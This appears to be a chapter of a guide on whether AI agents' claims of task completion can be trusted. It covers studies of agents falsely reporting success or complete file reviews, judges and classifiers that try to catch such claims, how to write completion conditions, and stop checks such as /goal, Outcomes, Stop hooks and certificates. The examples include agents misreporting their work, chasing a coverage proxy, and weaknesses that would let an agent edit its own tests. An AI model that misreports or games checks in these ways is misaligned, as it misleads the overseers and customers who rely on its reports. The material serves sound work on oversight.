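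These runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are much older than the models in the τ²-bench collection. The 71% figure shows how unreliable self-reports can be, but it isn't an estimate for current agents.

Current models still overstate their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's context window. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

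Even by this lenient measure, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and disclosed it in only 19.6%. If the agents also claimed a complete review every time they did one, slightly more than half of these claims were false.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the missing files. Runs with a false claim of completeness missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file. These rates don't apply to agent work in general, because the team deliberately built demanding reviews after simpler ones had failed to produce the behaviour reliably. The team also developed the tasks mainly with Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

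### Why telecom may be different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also inspect and operate her phone, so she can tell the agent if her data is still slow. Advani hypothesizes that this second source of information may prevent false successes.

Telecom is the only domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in more than the customer's role. Its tasks involve repairing a fault, not changing an order. Some require a transfer to a person, and Advani's method counts transfer wording as an admission of failure. Several of the method's claim phrases concern bookings, refunds and cancellations, so it may recognise fewer claims about a repaired phone.

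Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a version of the telecom tasks with no simulated customer. In that version, GPT-4.1 called its finish tool but scored zero on 63 of the 114 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 30. The run described earlier, in which an agent declared success at 27.5 megabits per second when the task required 200, came from this version. The pattern fits Advani's hypothesis, but the models differ from those in his collection, and Wang and colleagues caution that a zero score doesn't by itself show that the agent made a false claim. A proper test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a customer who can see the phone.

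### Judges that read the transcript

A common way to catch false claims of success is to have a judge model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models on about 200 τ²-bench runs, roughly half false successes and half true ones. Each judge output a verdict on whether the task was complete and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a score for suspected false success.

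He measured the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. A value of 1 means the judge ranks every false success above every true one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

No judge scored above 0.65. Advani tried showing them the whole transcript, removing the agent's last message, removing everything the agent said, giving them a checklist and asking them to go through the run turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, 0.64, when the agent's last message was removed. When Sonnet had the whole transcript, adding the full task specification, including the expected actions, raised its score only from 0.58 to 0.63.

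The judges seem to have responded to the agent's confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent admitted failing than when it claimed success, although it had failed in both cases. Four of the five judges also scored better when the last message was removed.

The AppWorld result, a best AUROC of 0.54, can't show whether a judge can tell a true claim from a false one. The judges had to say whether the task was complete, but Advani's test set contained only failed runs, half with a false report of success and half with an honest report of failure. A perfect judge would answer "no" to all of them and have no reason to rank one half above the other, so its AUROC would be about 0.5.

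Other experiments suggest that a judge's success depends on what it sees and what it has to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Advani's turn-by-turn prompt produced no such improvement, perhaps because faults inserted into scripted runs are easier to spot than agents' own mistakes.

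In *MCAIR* (2026), Xu, Song and colleagues tested judges on reports from small open models, including reports on tasks deliberately made impossible, such as by withholding a file. The judges had access to the files and varying amounts of the transcript, and scored 0.72 to 0.84. A judge can therefore be useful, but a company should test it on known true and false claims from its own agent before relying on it.

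### Simple text classifiers

Advani also built a monitor that counts words and two-word phrases in a run, without interpreting the task. It gives more weight to the rarer ones and learns from labelled examples which ones tend to go with false success. On tasks outside its training data, two versions reached an AUROC of 0.83 and 0.85. One of them takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

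Advani labeled the runs using phrases in the last message. A version of the classifier trained without that message did nearly as well as one trained only on it (0.924 against 0.934, in an easier test where the same tasks could appear in training), which suggests the classifier had not simply learned his phrase list.

Advani reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. The comparison is unfair to the judge, because the share of correct flags reported for each method implies that about 45% of the judge's runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. At that rate, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can catch no more than about 22% of false successes. The classifier still leads in AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are, but the size of its practical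 advantage is unknown.

The classifier has other limits:

- At a 10% flag rate, half of its flags were false alarms.
- When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, one version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.
- Its AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld measures how well it separates false reports of success from honest reports of failure. Anyone can do that by reading the status the agent recorded.

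The classifier learns how false successes tend to read, so it can't verify that a particular refund exists. Its best use, which Advani also recommends, is choosing which runs a person should check against the records first.

### Progress reports before the end

Agents also report on tasks that are still under way. Wang and colleagues tested these reports by telling agents on τ²-bench's telecom tasks to end each message to the customer with one of four tags:

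- **NEEDS_INFO:** the agent is still gathering information.
- **READY:** it is about to act but has changed nothing yet.
- **POST_OBS:** something has changed, but the task isn't done.
- **COMPLETED:** nothing remains to be done.

To find the correct tag, the team replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulated system and read its state. That state doesn't show which of the first two tags applies, so the team counted either one as correct before the agent made its first change.

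Four of the twelve models tested almost always left out the tag. The table shows how often five of the other eight gave the correct tag.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol* | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra* | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

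The asterisks mark two models that wrapped some or all of their replies in JSON, a format for structured data. The scoring program accepted the tag only at the end of a plain message, so it rejected these replies, and GPT-6 Astra initially scored zero at every stage. The table shows the scores after Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper. A company whose software required a plain tag would have received no usable report from Astra.

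The older models lost track mid-task, where most of their wrong tags named a stage that had already passed and a smaller share claimed completion too early. Astra made no mid-task errors, but it reported more than half of its completed tasks as unfinished. Claude Opus 5 showed a milder version of Astra's pattern, with 94.7% of its reports correct mid-task and 63.6% correct after completion.

Astra may have been waiting for the customer to confirm the repair. It never used COMPLETED in the 18 cases where the task ended with a transfer to a person, or in 42 other cases where the customer hadn't yet said the problem was solved. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable when the customer can see the phone, but software that waits for COMPLETED would keep the agent working after the job was done.

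The meaning of the tag can also change with the situation. In a separate scripted test, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the model needed for the last step and assigned that step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the user's task was no closer to being finished. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do.

When asked again after a false report of COMPLETED, the model repeated the report in all 820 follow-ups. When the model had only left out its tag, a direct question produced the correct stage 98% of the time, though the correct answer in every case was NEEDS_INFO.

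Progress reports in ordinary prose can be just as misleading. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" while trying to improve a learning program. The program's average score was about 17, and the version it was supposed to beat scored 3,395. The agent had not compared the two.

### Letting the report end the run

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when software acts on agents' own reports of completion. They gave eight models two-step tasks and varied what could end the run, with 576 runs in each setting.

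| What decides whether to continue | Task done | Stopped because the tag was missing | Stopped on a false COMPLETED | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tag | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| Whether the reply contains a tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Software that reads the task's state | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| The same software, with permission to use default values | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

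In the first setting, missing tags stopped far more runs than false claims did, so a developer who checks only for false claims of success would miss the more common problem.

In the last two settings, software checked the recorded state to see whether both steps were done and, if they weren't, sent the model a message to continue. This helped only when the message also allowed the model to use default values for missing details. The simulated user had already given that permission in the first two settings, so the last row is the fairer comparison.

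The experiment compares whole set-ups, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. For example, only the first setting included instructions about tags, and one model completed 25 percentage points fewer tasks without them. But the 81.1% result still shows that software can get more tasks finished by checking the state and giving the model a workable instruction to continue.

### What a completion claim is worth

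How far to trust a claim depends on how often the agent succeeds in the first place. If s is the agent's success rate and f is the share of its failures that come with a claim of success, the chance that a claimed task is really done is

P = s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

This assumes that every successful run also makes a claim. The table applies it to Advani's counts.

| Test | Done, among all runs | Done, among runs that claim success |
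|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 89% |
| Retail | 78% | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | 99.6% |
| AppWorld, runs with a recorded status | 24% | 29% |

An agent's claim of success is moderately useful evidence in the airline tasks but adds almost nothing in AppWorld. Suppose the airline agents took on harder tasks, succeeded only 20% of the time, and still claimed success in 45% of their failures. Only about 36% of their claims would then be true. Claims of success are therefore least reliable on difficult tasks, where checking the work also tends to take the most effort.

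Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't solve this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. The estimates matched the results best when a sentence in the prompt told the agent to look for bugs. A sentence asking for honesty can also help. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, one small model falsely reported success in 81% of its runs when told not to give up easily, and still did so in 33% when told to report failures and limitations.

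An agent's report that a task is unfinished also needs checking. Such reports were always right in AppWorld, but Astra reported more than half of the telecom tasks it had completed as unfinished. The shop that sold the boots should therefore check the payment record both before retrying a refund and before closing the case.

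## Writing a completion condition

A shop can check its payment record for a refund only because someone has decided what the record should show. For longer tasks, someone has to write that decision down before the run starts. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users give a coding agent a condition to work towards over many turns, and both have published advice on writing one.

### From "improve performance" to a full condition

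As OpenAI's *Prompting* explains, the text of a Codex Goal is both the starting instruction and the test of completion. OpenAI's main example is an online checkout that responds too slowly. "Improve performance" doesn't work as a condition, because a gain of one millisecond would satisfy it and a further gain is nearly always possible. A better version asks for a p95 latency below 120 milliseconds on the checkout benchmark, with the correctness tests still passing. (The p95 latency is the time within which 95% of requests get a response, and the benchmark is a repeatable test that measures it.)

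The full version has six parts:

1. **Name the end state.** The p95 latency is below 120 ms.
2. **Name the evidence that will prove it.** The checkout benchmark shows the figure.
3. **State what must not change.** All the correctness tests still pass.
4. **Set the permitted files and tools.** The agent may use only the checkout service, the benchmark's data files and the related tests.
5. **Say how to choose the next attempt.** After each change, the agent records what it changed, what the benchmark showed and which experiment looks best next.
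6. **Say when to give up.** If the benchmark can't run or no valid options remain, the agent stops and reports what it tried, what it found, what is blocking it and what it needs.

Suppose the checkout starts at 180 ms. The condition gives a clear answer for each of these results:

| Result | Is it done? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The latency falls to 135 ms. | No | Keep working, because an improvement isn't the target. |
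| The latency falls to 112 ms, but some correctness tests fail. | No | Repair or undo the change that broke them. |
| The latency falls to 112 ms and all the tests pass. | Yes, if the agent kept to the permitted files | Stop and report the evidence. |
| The benchmark won't run. | Nobody can tell | Report the problem without claiming success. |

OpenAI's wording still leaves two gaps. OpenAI lets the agent use the benchmark's data and the tests but doesn't specify whether the agent may edit them. An agent that cut the sample shopping basket from fifty items to one could get below 120 ms without making the shop faster. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the condition is met if the benchmark shows 118 ms on one run and 123 ms on the next, although it advises users to plan for unreliable benchmarks. Two more sentences would fix this: the agent may not edit the benchmark, its data or the existing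 tests, and the latency must be below 120 ms in three consecutive runs.

For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* recommends that a completion condition include one measurable end state, a stated check and any constraints that matter. Its sample constraint, that no other test file changes, addresses the editing problem. Claude Code's permission settings still apply while a goal is active, and they can restrict the agent more firmly than a constraint written in the condition. Anthropic also suggests adding a limit, such as 20 turns. The condition must be something the agent's own output can demonstrate, because the model that evaluates it reads only the conversation.

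The three parts are probably enough for a short task with someone nearby. If the agent will work overnight, it helps to add instructions on how to choose the next attempt and what to report if it gets stuck. Claude Code accepts conditions of up to 4,000 characters, so there is room for both.

The six parts also work for tasks that have no benchmark. For the boots refund, the end state is one refund of 80 dollars to the original card, and the evidence is the payment record. The rest of the customer's order must stay unchanged. The agent may look up orders, issue refunds and write to the customer. If a refund call returns an error, the agent must read the payment record before trying again. If it can't find the order, it passes the case to a colleague.

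### Rubrics for work without a single measurement

No single figure shows that a market report or a company valuation is good enough, so the condition has to be a rubric. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* recommends criteria that a grader can score separately. "The data looks good" is too vague, but a grader can check whether a file has a price column with numbers in it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, also asks for independent criteria that someone else could check and get the same result.

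If no rubric exists, Anthropic suggests showing the model a piece of work known to be good, asking what makes it good and turning the answer into criteria. Someone should then remove any criteria based on accidental features of the example, such as a report happening to be twelve pages long.

Anthropic's own sample rubric contains a criterion that needs more work. It is for a discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that values a company by its expected future cash, and it requires growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable". Two graders could agree that the assumptions are stated and disagree about whether they are reasonable. A more gradeable version might be:

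- The "Assumptions" sheet gives a growth rate for each forecast year.
- It also gives the company's average growth over the last five years.
- Any forecast rate more than three percentage points above that average has a written reason and a source.

The three-point limit is invented, and someone who knows the industry should set the real one. A grader can answer each of these criteria with yes or no, and the agent can see from a "no" what to fix, but meeting them all doesn't prove that the forecast is right.

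*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) pairs each criterion with the exact event that satisfies it. For example, an agent must verify that files have a backup before deleting them, and it passes if it called the backup-checking tool before any deletion. With this condition alone, an agent that found no backup and deleted the files anyway would also pass, so the condition should also cover what the tool returned.

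Several design choices affect how well a model's grades match people's. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, tested some of them with 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 research requests. They measured agreement with a score on which 1 is perfect:

- With yes-or-no grading, agreement was 0.72–0.76. Allowing "partially satisfied" lowered it to 0.53–0.57, though some drop is to be expected because two graders agree less easily on three options than on two.
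- Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.04.
- Having a model expand the criteria with extra wording and examples lowered agreement by about 0.2.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) also found that representative examples improved agreement between human and automated raters. Added context helped too, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce agreement. Both studies used models that are now at least a generation old, but short criteria with an example or two are also easier for people to check.

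Sharma and colleagues also separate mandatory criteria from optional ones. A total score of 60% doesn't show whether a report lacks something essential or only some polish. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) gives an example from a Korean writing rubric with 16 criteria. Model-written essays had a higher total, mainly because of formal features and organisation, while student essays had the highest or joint-highest scores for creativity and natural phrasing. A completion condition should therefore require the work to meet every mandatory criterion, whatever its total score.

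Disagreement among graders can show which criterion is ambiguous, but a person has to decide what it should mean. Having a model rewrite the criterion may not bring the graders closer to human judgment. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria that divided a panel of five model graders. On news summaries, agreement within the panel rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

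Han and Kim also describe a criterion that a reply meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Two graders passed a reply made up entirely of questions. One correctly explained that the reply should fail, but still recorded a pass. Wording each criterion so that "yes" always means "good" should make this mistake less likely.

### Why a standard is hard to write down

Even a careful condition leaves things out, partly because people don't state what they expect everyone to know. This is common in coding. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that migrated the rules an old program stated as explicit checks but missed rules hidden in settings and database queries. One missed rule prevented users from deleting certain codes and depended partly on a value the program loaded from its database at startup.

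An agent may also recognise an unstated requirement and skip it. *TestJack* (2026) points out that an agent gets no credit for behaviour the tests don't check, and that the instructions around it often call for minimal changes. The condition should therefore include every requirement that matters, even if it seems obvious. For anything the condition leaves out, *SWE-Clar* (2026) sensibly instructs the agent to choose something reasonable that fits the known requirements, without inventing new mandatory rules, and to identify anything unfinished.

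Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests with unstated requirements, such as keeping files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the requests. The rate for ordinary requests is probably higher, because the team kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Newer models may also do better.

Other requirements emerge only during the work, especially in research. Suppose a company asks for the size of the market for waterproof boots. The agent finds that one trade body counts sales in shops and another counts shipments from factories. The company couldn't have chosen between the two definitions without knowing that both existed.

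In Scrum, a widely used method for organising software teams, developers renegotiate the scope with the person responsible for the product if the work turns out differently than expected, but the overall goal stays the same (Scrum Guides, 2020). Codex users can similarly adjust the constraints during a run. A person should approve such changes, because an agent that can rewrite its own completion condition can always meet it.

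An agent can also pursue a proxy at the expense of the real aim. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case in which Codex searched for bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library. Codex kept returning to the same part of the code, so the engineers added a target for coverage, the amount of code it examined. Codex then concentrated on coverage and did a poor job of finding bugs. The engineers got much better results when they dropped the target and ran a separate session for each of the five most promising areas, plus one that was free to explore the rest.

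People may also disagree about whether the work is good enough. The finance director and the sales director might want different things from the same research brief, so the condition should name the reader the brief has to satisfy. Experts in the same field disagree too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined doctors' verdicts on AI answers to medical questions and found that disagreement depended mostly on the case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when missing information could have settled the matter. Supplying that information may help, but its absence explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

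Finally, some effects appear only after the run has ended. For example, a customer might return boots too late because a shop's agent gave the wrong deadline, and the shop might then refuse them. A condition checked at the end of the chat can't cover that refusal, but it can require the agent's date to match the order record. The shop can also review a sample of chats once the return deadlines have passed.

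### Too narrow or too loose

A condition can also rule out the right solution. OpenAI's example is "Fix the failing checkout test", which may be too narrow if the fault is in other software that the checkout depends on. "Improve the whole system" is too broad, because there is nothing definite to check. OpenAI prefers asking for the whole checkout test suite to pass without changing how the public interface behaves.

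Trail of Bits made both mistakes. When its engineers gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, Codex found none. When they replaced the explanation with one sentence about the type of bug, it found many. The company reported nine of them, and three had been fixed by July 2026. The instruction to "find bugs" in a named project didn't define when Codex was done, and Codex kept running and reported bugs with no practical effect. These results come from one company's joint project with OpenAI, not a controlled comparison.

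An agent that meets its completion condition without doing the job is harder to notice than one whose search finds nothing or whose bill keeps growing. This can happen when the condition is so loose that it accepts almost anything. It can also happen when the condition is narrow, for example if the agent makes one named test pass while the fault remains.

The best protection is to specify the result precisely and leave the method open. Trail of Bits recommends describing the outcome in as much detail as it needs and saying almost nothing about how to reach it. OpenAI's advice to say how the agent should choose its next attempt is compatible with this, since the checkout example asks only for a record of each experiment. Limiting which files the agent can change is riskier. If the delay comes from a database outside the checkout service, the agent can't fix it, but it would at least reveal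 the problem by following the instruction to report what is blocking it.

A condition should also state what doesn't count as done. Trail of Bits treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and tells Codex to continue. This rule makes sense for a large program that probably still has bugs, but it needs a budget in case there are none to find. The agent's reports also need a strict check, because it can finish only by reporting a bug. In the company's search for bugs in the Rust compiler, two model judges had to accept each finding before a human did the final check.

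Before a run, Trail of Bits also asks Codex to find and rule out shortcuts that would satisfy the draft condition. Its engineers noticed that Codex often didn't read a whole codebase even when told to, so they built a tool that records which lines it has read. A person should still approve the final wording, because model-expanded criteria did so badly in Sharma and colleagues' test.

### What a team can write once

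Much of a completion condition can stay the same from one task to the next. Scrum teams, for example, have a "definition of done", a formal description of the quality every usable addition to a product must reach. If an organisation has its own standard, all its Scrum teams must follow it as a minimum. Work that doesn't meet the definition can't be released and goes back on the to-do list.

Acceptance criteria describe what one particular item on that list must do. *What is the difference between the DoD and Acceptance Criteria?*, a page on Scrum.org, notes that they aren't formally part of Scrum but calls them a valuable addition. An agent's condition can combine the two:

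| Setting | Written once, for every task | Written for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Every action the agent reports appears in the company's records. | The payment system shows one refund of 80 dollars to the original card. |
| Coding | The existing tests pass, and the agent hasn't edited them. | The p95 latency is below 120 ms in three consecutive runs. |
| Research | Every figure appears in a quotation from its source. | The brief gives the charging company's latest quarterly profit or loss. |

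Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* shows how to store the reusable part of a completion condition in a file of instructions for Claude Code. In its example, an agent that changes a web page must open the page in a browser, try the change as a user would, check for new errors or warnings, and measure the page's performance. If any step fails, the agent fixes the problem and starts again from the first step. The condition for a particular task can then be short, such as a score of at least 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, with a limit of five tries.

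Teams should adapt reusable rules to their own work before adopting them. *The "Definition of Done" for AI Agents* (2026), another Scrum.org page, suggests a cap of five steps or two dollars per task. Five steps might be enough for a refund, but the checkout agent could use them up before its second experiment. It also suggests sending a customer to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold such as 70%. Given the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, this rule would often let a failing agent continue. A rule based on recorded events, such as two failed refund calls, would be safer.

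## Checking the condition while the agent works

A completion condition affects a run only if something tests it before the run ends. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer software that does this when an agent tries to stop. If the condition isn't met, the software sends the agent back to work, usually with a reason.

The table compares four checks from these companies with an experimental one, in which a program checks a formal certificate. Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents.

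| Check | Who decides | What it can see | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in Codex | The agent that did the work | Its own conversation and anything it looks up | It accepts weak evidence for its own work. |
| `/goal` in Claude Code | A small separate model | The condition and the conversation | It believes a claim that no tool result supports, or relies on an old result. |
| Outcomes in Claude Managed Agents | A grader with its own context | The work and a rubric | It misjudges a criterion. |
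| Stop hook | Usually a script | Whatever the script looks up | It passes any fault that the script doesn't test for. |
| Certificate | A fixed program | A list of required answers and a record of tool results | It misses anything that the list leaves out. |

### Codex Goals: the agent audits itself

A Codex Goal belongs to one conversation. The software stores the objective, its status and the budget used so far, so a restart doesn't erase them. A turn is a stretch of work that ends with a reply to the user. According to OpenAI, when the agent finishes a turn, the software starts another only if the Goal is active and within budget, no other work is pending and the user hasn't sent a new message.

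The software then sends the agent a prompt that repeats the objective and requires the agent to check it against concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output, before declaring it complete. Once the evidence supports completion, the agent marks the Goal complete.

Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, suggests that /goal consists mainly of two prompts, one for continuing the work and one for when the budget runs out. Shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, read the source code and emphasizes the software around the prompts, which counts tokens and time and controls when a turn may start. The agent can report that a Goal is complete or blocked, but it can't extend its own budget. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, also describes a continuation prompt that the software inserts between turns. In all three accounts, the software controls whether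 the agent may continue, while the model judges whether the work is done.

This check has better access to the evidence than the other check that relies on a model reading the conversation, because the agent can open a file or run the benchmark again. But the agent is judging its own work, and agents tend to overestimate their success. OpenAI says whether a Goal is complete depends on the evidence, but the agent chooses which evidence to collect and decides what it shows. The guide gives no figures on how often these audits are wrong.

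If the agent uses no tools in a turn that the software started, the software doesn't start another automatically. This safeguard keeps an agent that only talks about continuing from wasting turns, but it doesn't catch a false claim of completion.

### One cycle of /goal

In Claude Code, a separate model decides. Anthropic gives the example of a condition that all tests in a folder named `test/auth` pass and that the lint step is clean. (A linter is a program that flags suspicious or badly formatted code.) An invented run with this condition might go like this:

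1. The developer types `/goal` followed by the condition. Claude Code starts a turn at once, with the condition as the instruction.
2. Claude runs the tests, repairs two failures and runs the tests again. They all pass, and it reports this to the developer.
3. Claude Code sends the condition and the whole conversation to a small, fast model, by default one of Anthropic's Haiku models. The evaluator answers "not yet met" and gives a reason: the conversation contains no lint result.
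4. Claude Code starts another turn, and Claude takes the reason as guidance. It runs the linter, gets four warnings, edits the code and runs the linter again without warnings.
5. The evaluator reads the longer conversation and answers "met". Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.

The evaluator helped in step 3, because Claude would otherwise have stopped without running the linter. But its last verdict may be wrong. Claude edited the code in step 4 and didn't rerun the tests, so the test result in the conversation is out of date. A careful evaluator would detect this from the order of events, but it can't run the tests itself. The developer can reduce the risk by requiring both commands to succeed after the last edit.

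The evaluator has the same difficulty if Claude writes that the linter found nothing but never ran it. A good evaluator would ask for the output, but Advani found that models reading transcripts often trust an agent's confident wording. A fresh model has no stake in the agent's work, but it still depends on what the agent chose to show.

If background work such as a test suite is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code also postpones the evaluation until a later turn ends with nothing running. After 30 minutes, it prompts Claude to read the output and fix or stop anything that is stuck. It then doubles the waiting time, up to two hours.

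This check is very easy to set up, and Anthropic says its cost is usually negligible compared with that of the agent's work. The evaluator can also mark a condition as impossible, which ends the goal without success.

### One cycle of Outcomes

The grader in Outcomes judges the work itself. Anthropic describes the cycle as a series of events that a developer's program can follow. Its example is a spreadsheet that values the retailer Costco. The cycle below adds an invented fault:

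1. The developer sends a `user.define_outcome` event with a description of the spreadsheet, a rubric and a maximum number of rounds. The default is 3 and the limit is 20. The agent starts work immediately.
2. The agent builds the spreadsheet and saves it in an output folder.
3. The service emits `span.outcome_evaluation_start` with the number 0, for the first evaluation. A grader compares the spreadsheet with the rubric in a separate context, so the agent's explanations of its choices don't influence it.
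4. While the grader works, `span.outcome_evaluation_ongoing` events show that it is still running. They don't reveal its reasoning.
5. The service emits `span.outcome_evaluation_end` with the result `needs_revision`. An explanation lists which criteria passed and failed. Here, the spreadsheet lacks a required table that shows how the valuation changes with different assumptions.
6. The service returns the explanation to the agent, which adds the table. A second evaluation starts, with the number 1. This time, the result is `satisfied` and the session becomes idle.

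The separate context matters most when the agent has justified a shortcut in its own reasoning. For example, the agent might have decided that four years of revenue data were enough, although the rubric asks for five. The grader doesn't see that reasoning, so it finds only that a year is missing. It could also reject a sensible exception, such as four years of data for a company that has existed for only four years, unless the spreadsheet explains the gap.

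Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using Outcomes had a success rate up to 10 points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. In internal file-creation benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. Anthropic sells this product, and it published its own figures without giving the number of tasks, the models or the scoring method. It is also unclear whether the ordinary loop had as many attempts, so part of the gain might come from extra rounds of work. Some improvement is plausible, because an agent that learns which criterion it missed can fix the problem.

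Outcomes still depends on the grader applying each criterion correctly. The grader marked the charging-station brief described earlier as `satisfied` in the third round, although the quotation given for one company's loss contained no loss figure.

### A script that can block the stop

A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a particular point in its work. A Stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes responding and can check the actual state of the files. For example, it might run the test suite and let Claude stop only if every test passes.

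Claude Code gives the hook some data about the session, including the agent's final message and a list of background tasks. The hook replies with an exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. Anthropic explains the effect of each:

- Code 0 means that the hook has no objection, so Claude can stop.
- Code 2 blocks the stop. Claude Code passes the hook's error message to Claude, which continues with that message as guidance.
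- Any other code counts as a failure of the hook, and on most events Claude Code carries on as if there were no objection.

The last rule is easy to get wrong. Test programs commonly return 1 when a test fails, so a hook consisting only of the test command might let Claude stop despite failing tests. Anthropic's sample script avoids this by printing an instruction to fix the tests and returning 2 when they fail. A developer can also configure a hook to block the stop if the hook itself fails.

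To prevent endless loops, Anthropic's troubleshooting page recommends a script that lets Claude stop if a Stop hook has already sent it back. A hook that follows this advice tests the condition only once, so Claude could attempt a repair, fail, and stop with the tests still failing. It is safer to run the tests each time Claude tries to stop and end the loop after a fixed number of attempts.

Claude Code has its own cap, which overrides the hook after eight blocks in a row. But the count resets whenever Claude uses a tool, so an agent that keeps attempting repairs that fail may never reach the cap. The script therefore needs its own count of blocks, or the run needs a budget.

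A Stop hook can also block Claude at the wrong moment, because it runs after every response, even when Claude is asking the developer a question. If the tests are failing because Claude needs a decision, sending it back to work won't help. The related TaskCompleted hook runs when an agent marks an item on its task list as complete, which is often a better time to check that the work is done.

Scripts can't judge whether an explanation is clear or a source is reliable. For this, Claude Code supports hooks that call a model, and `/goal` is a ready-made version of one. An experimental type of hook starts a second agent that can look for evidence by reading files and searching the code for up to 50 turns before it decides. Its verdict can still vary from one run to the next.

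### Evidence-carrying termination

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a stricter check for questions that an agent answers from tool results. The agent can stop only if it submits a certificate that links every answer to its evidence, and a program can then repeat the calculation. Liu calls this evidence-carrying termination, or ECT. It uses three documents:

- The **task contract** lists the answers required, which products, people or dates they concern, how many records must support each one, which calculations are allowed and how much rounding is acceptable. The agent can't write or change it during the run.
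- The **evidence ledger** contains a receipt for each tool call. The receipt identifies the call, shows whether it succeeded and records what the result covers.
- The **certificate** contains the agent's answers. For each one, it gives the name of the answer, its value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.

Suppose the boot shop asks an agent how many more pairs it sold in September than in August. In this invented case, the contract requires one answer, called "increase", from two receipts, and the only permitted calculation is September minus August. Receipt R1 shows 310 pairs of boots for August, and R2 shows 355 for September. The main entry in the certificate is

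(increase, 45, [R1, R2], September − August)

The certificate also contains two digests, which are short codes computed from the task description and the ledger. If someone changes either document, its digest no longer matches. The program makes these checks in order:

| Check | What must hold | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The digest matches the task description. | The agent reuses a certificate from a different question. |
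| Record | The task number and the ledger's digest match. | R2 has changed since the agent wrote the certificate. |
| Coverage | Every required answer is present, with no conflicting receipts or forbidden extras. | The certificate omits the increase. |
| Evidence | Each receipt exists, and its tool call succeeded and passed validation. | R2 contains an error message. |
| Scope | The number of receipts, the product and the dates are right. | R2 counts sandals. |
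| Calculation | The contract permits this calculation. | The agent divides the two numbers. |
| Replay | The program gets the same value from the receipts. | The certificate gives an increase of 54. |

In the example, the program calculates 355 − 310 = 45 and allows the agent to stop. If any check fails, it returns "continue" with a code for the reason. It also returns "continue" if the checking program itself breaks down, whereas a broken Stop hook usually lets the agent stop.

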